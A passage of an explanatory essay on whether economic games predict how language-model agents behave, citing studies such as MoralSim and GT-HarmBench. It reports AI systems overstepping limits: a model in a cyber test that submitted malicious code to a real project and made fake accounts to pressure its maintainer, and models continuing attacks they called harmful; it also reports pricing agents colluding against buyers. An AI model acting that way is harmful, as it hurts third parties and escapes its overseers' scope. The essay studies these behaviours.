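Here *a* measures concern for the partner's money relative to the model's own, and the other letters are the weights on money, equality and the environment. The estimates also allowed for imperfect play, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move or occasionally choosing at random. Otherwise, short-sighted play could be mistaken for selfishness.

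When the models had no instructions about what to value, their answers to the simple questions implied that *a* was about one half. That means equal concern for both players' money, as in Mei and colleagues' estimate for the early chatbots. Their play in all three games implied that *a* was close to zero. The difference persisted in the last round, where planning ahead no longer matters. The models earned more for themselves than their answers predicted.

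This makes it hard to generalise from the dictator game, since a model that splits money equally when its only task is to divide it may still put its own earnings first when the other player also acts. However, telling the models exactly what rule the partner would follow may have made the partner seem like a machine whose earnings don't matter. Repeating the test with partners described as people would help separate the two explanations.

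The games predicted one another better. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model perfectly followed the priorities in its instructions. But the models were assigned 23 characters to play, such as someone who cares only about their own money, and were given the same description in both games, so the result mainly shows that assigned priorities carry over between games. Three models are also too few to show whether a model that is kinder than others in one game is also kinder in the next.

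Even models told what to prioritize followed that instruction more closely in some games than in others. If models told to care only about the environment had fully complied, the estimated weight they gave it would have been 1. It averaged 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the common-resource game.

Another reason for caution is that a model can match people's results without sharing the habits that produced them. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared 764 people with copies of Llama 3.3 70B that had different attitudes to risk. Pairs of players gathered food along a path that became more rewarding and more dangerous the further they went, and each pair's position was midway between its members' choices. Among both people and models, bold and cautious partners moved towards each other. People also responded to their partner's latest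 move, but the study detected no such response in the models. People and models would therefore probably react differently if a partner suddenly stopped compromising, even though their averages looked alike.

### The same payoffs in a realistic story

Agents usually meet a dilemma within a situation, not as a table of payoffs. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested how much this matters using a set of games called MoralSim. Nine models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game, each in a neutral version and as three business stories. In one story, two companies train competing language models and can violate users' privacy to gain an advantage. If 100 new users arrive in a month, each company gets 50 when both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate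 it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each.

All nine models cooperated more in the stories, where their average rates ranged from 8 to 76 per cent, than in the neutral games, where they ranged from 0 to 34 per cent. But the order of the models changed little. The correlation between the two versions, calculated from the published averages, is 0.89, so the neutral games were a good guide to which models would cooperate more in the stories.

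Cooperation rates in the neutral version predicted less well how much each model would cooperate in the stories. GPT-4o and o3-mini both cooperated 20 per cent of the time in the neutral version, but in the stories GPT-4o's rate rose to 68 per cent and o3-mini's to 47 per cent. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.98. This was also an easy test of prediction, because the payoffs, partners and answer format stayed much the same.

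For most models, cooperation was highest in a story where the alternative was to cheat a business partner, and lowest in the one about users' privacy, where the harm fell on people outside the game. A test of how a model treats the other player may therefore be a poor predictor of how it treats third parties. All nine models also cooperated less when a low payoff could eliminate them, a pressure absent from the standard games.

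*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of stories and found a less encouraging result. It contains 1,535 one-shot scenarios about risks from AI, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival state will do. Each model answered for both sides. On average across 15 models, both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas.

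When the researchers then removed the stories and left only the payoffs, with the options labelled A and B, both sides defected about 91 per cent of the time. The table compares these results with Affonso's cooperation rates for the same models in neutral games, most of which lasted ten rounds.

| Model | Both sides cooperate, with story | Both sides cooperate, payoffs only | Cooperation in Affonso's games |
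|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 69–72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 69–72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | not tested | 56% |

At least 11 of the 14 models tested both ways never reached mutual cooperation when they saw only the payoffs. In the stories, the same 11 reached it between 2 and 98 per cent of the time. Since all 11 had the same rate of zero with payoffs alone, that result couldn't have predicted these differences.

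The differences between models in Affonso's games don't match those in the stories. Across the seven models in the table, the correlation between the two is about zero. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was more cooperative than GPT-5 Mini in Affonso's games but less cooperative in the stories. However, the two studies differ in the number of rounds, the partners and how they count cooperation, and seven models are far too few for a firm conclusion.

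A more detailed account of a model's habits might have predicted its behavior better. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round of Affonso's games, and a player who cooperates only while it benefits them would also defect in a one-shot story. GPT-5 Mini is harder to explain this way, because it cooperated rarely in the repeated games and often in the one-shot stories, even though cooperation can benefit a player only in the repeated games.

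The stories may have changed what the models were choosing between. An arms race endangers many people besides the two ministers, so a model may vote for limits to protect them rather than its rival. It may also recognise that limits are the responsible answer, and it loses nothing by giving it. The presence of numerical payoffs doesn't by itself explain the change. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to the stories, the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and one other game fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, and it stopped cooperating only when the story was removed.

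### When cooperation harms the buyer

If both players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone gains, because the game affects no one else. In a market, two sellers may cooperate at the buyers' expense.

Suppose two shops sell the same mug. Each shop pays $4 per mug and can charge $8 or $10. Every day 100 people buy one mug each from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two shops if the prices are equal.

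| Prices | Shop 1 earns | Shop 2 earns | Buyers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $300 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Shop 1 charges $8, shop 2 charges $10 | $400 | $0 | $800 |
| Both charge $8 | $200 | $200 | $800 |

For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price at $10. If both cooperate, their joint profit rises by $200, all of which comes from the buyers.

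In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly arrived at prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompts strongly affected how high prices went. The researchers traced part of the result to the models' worry about starting a price war, and they found similar behaviour in auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose quantities of several products instead of prices, and they divided the market between them.

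Avoiding a price war benefits even a seller that seeks only its own profit, so high prices don't show that a model cares about its competitors. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research in which much simpler programs, which learn by trial and error and understand no language, also learned to keep prices high.

Pricing would be a useful test of whether these games predict how models behave as agents. Researchers could rank models by how often they cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then by how far their prices exceed the competitive level when they run a shop. If the two rankings agreed, cooperation in the game would predict agents' pricing, and buyers could expect to pay more when dealing with models that cooperate more.

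### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

A 2026 incident shows that a model's behaviour during a task can differ greatly from its answers to questions about the task. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

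Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation with simulated tools, so nobody could be hurt (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, software replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 statements into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

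With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued in situations where they said that doing so would hurt real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it more often suspected that it was being tested. The size of the gap depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

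The incident tests stated judgement rather than game play, and all the tasks in the experiments concerned cybersecurity. It still matters for the games because a model's answer in a dictator game is more like its reply to a direct question than like its conduct during a task. In both the game and the question, the model reads a short description, makes one choice and has no unfinished work that a considerate answer would interfere with.

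In the task, the attack was a way for Mythos 5 to reach its goal. It often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was part of the simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues judged its reasons invalid. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks favours models that reach convenient conclusions, but they describe their evidence as indirect. A model trained this way could be considerate in every game and still act badly when being considerate would mean failing at its task.

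### Dispositions and circumstances

Some evidence suggests that game play reflects a lasting disposition, because similar patterns recur across games and settings. In MoralSim, models ranked in roughly the same order whether a game was presented neutrally or as a business story. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same internal adjustment changed how much the model gave, trusted and contributed. Anthropic's models have been among the most cooperative in several studies with different games, and they also had the best average results in *GT-HarmBench*.

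Claude 3.7 Sonnet was generous and cooperative in Li and Shirado's experiments, and it ran Anthropic's office shop at a loss, which is a rough match between games and work. But this is a single case, chosen with both results known. GPT-4o played at least as generously in most of the same games but never ran the shop, and we don't know whether a less generous player would have given away less stock.

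The shop also illustrates the opposite view. A routine that makes an agent check costs before quoting a price, like the one Anthropic added later, could easily matter more than the agent's tendency to choose equal splits.

Other features of the surroundings can have large effects. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. Cobben and colleagues tried to reduce conflict by adding contracts or messages between the players. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, and crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages. Recommendations from a trusted mediator worked much better, raising the share of socially best outcomes across all the games in the study by 31 percentage points. The models may simply have been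 following advice, though agents also follow advice in their work.

A person or model can have a consistent disposition and still behave very differently as circumstances change. For example, someone can be more generous than her colleagues in every job she holds but give away much less as a debt collector than as a charity worker. Similarly, games might predict which of two models would concede more under the same instructions, but not whether either would concede too much. MoralSim supports this limited kind of prediction, but comparing Affonso's games with *GT-HarmBench* suggests that even the models' ranking can change when the setting changes enough.

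I expect games to predict best when an agent's work involves a similar choice, such as dividing the gains from a deal or deciding whether to keep its promises to a regular supplier. They are less likely to predict whether an agent respects the limits of its task, because players in these games can't break the rules. In the dictator game, for example, a player can keep all of the $10 she is given to divide, but she has no way to take more.

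Researchers could start a direct test with models they already use. At least two, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, appear in both Huang and colleagues' games and AISI's experiments. Huang and colleagues would first need to report the models' average gifts, contributions and cooperation rates, not just how far their choices were from people's. A company choosing an agent now would learn more by testing each candidate on the actual work, with someone on the other side trying to take advantage of the agent.
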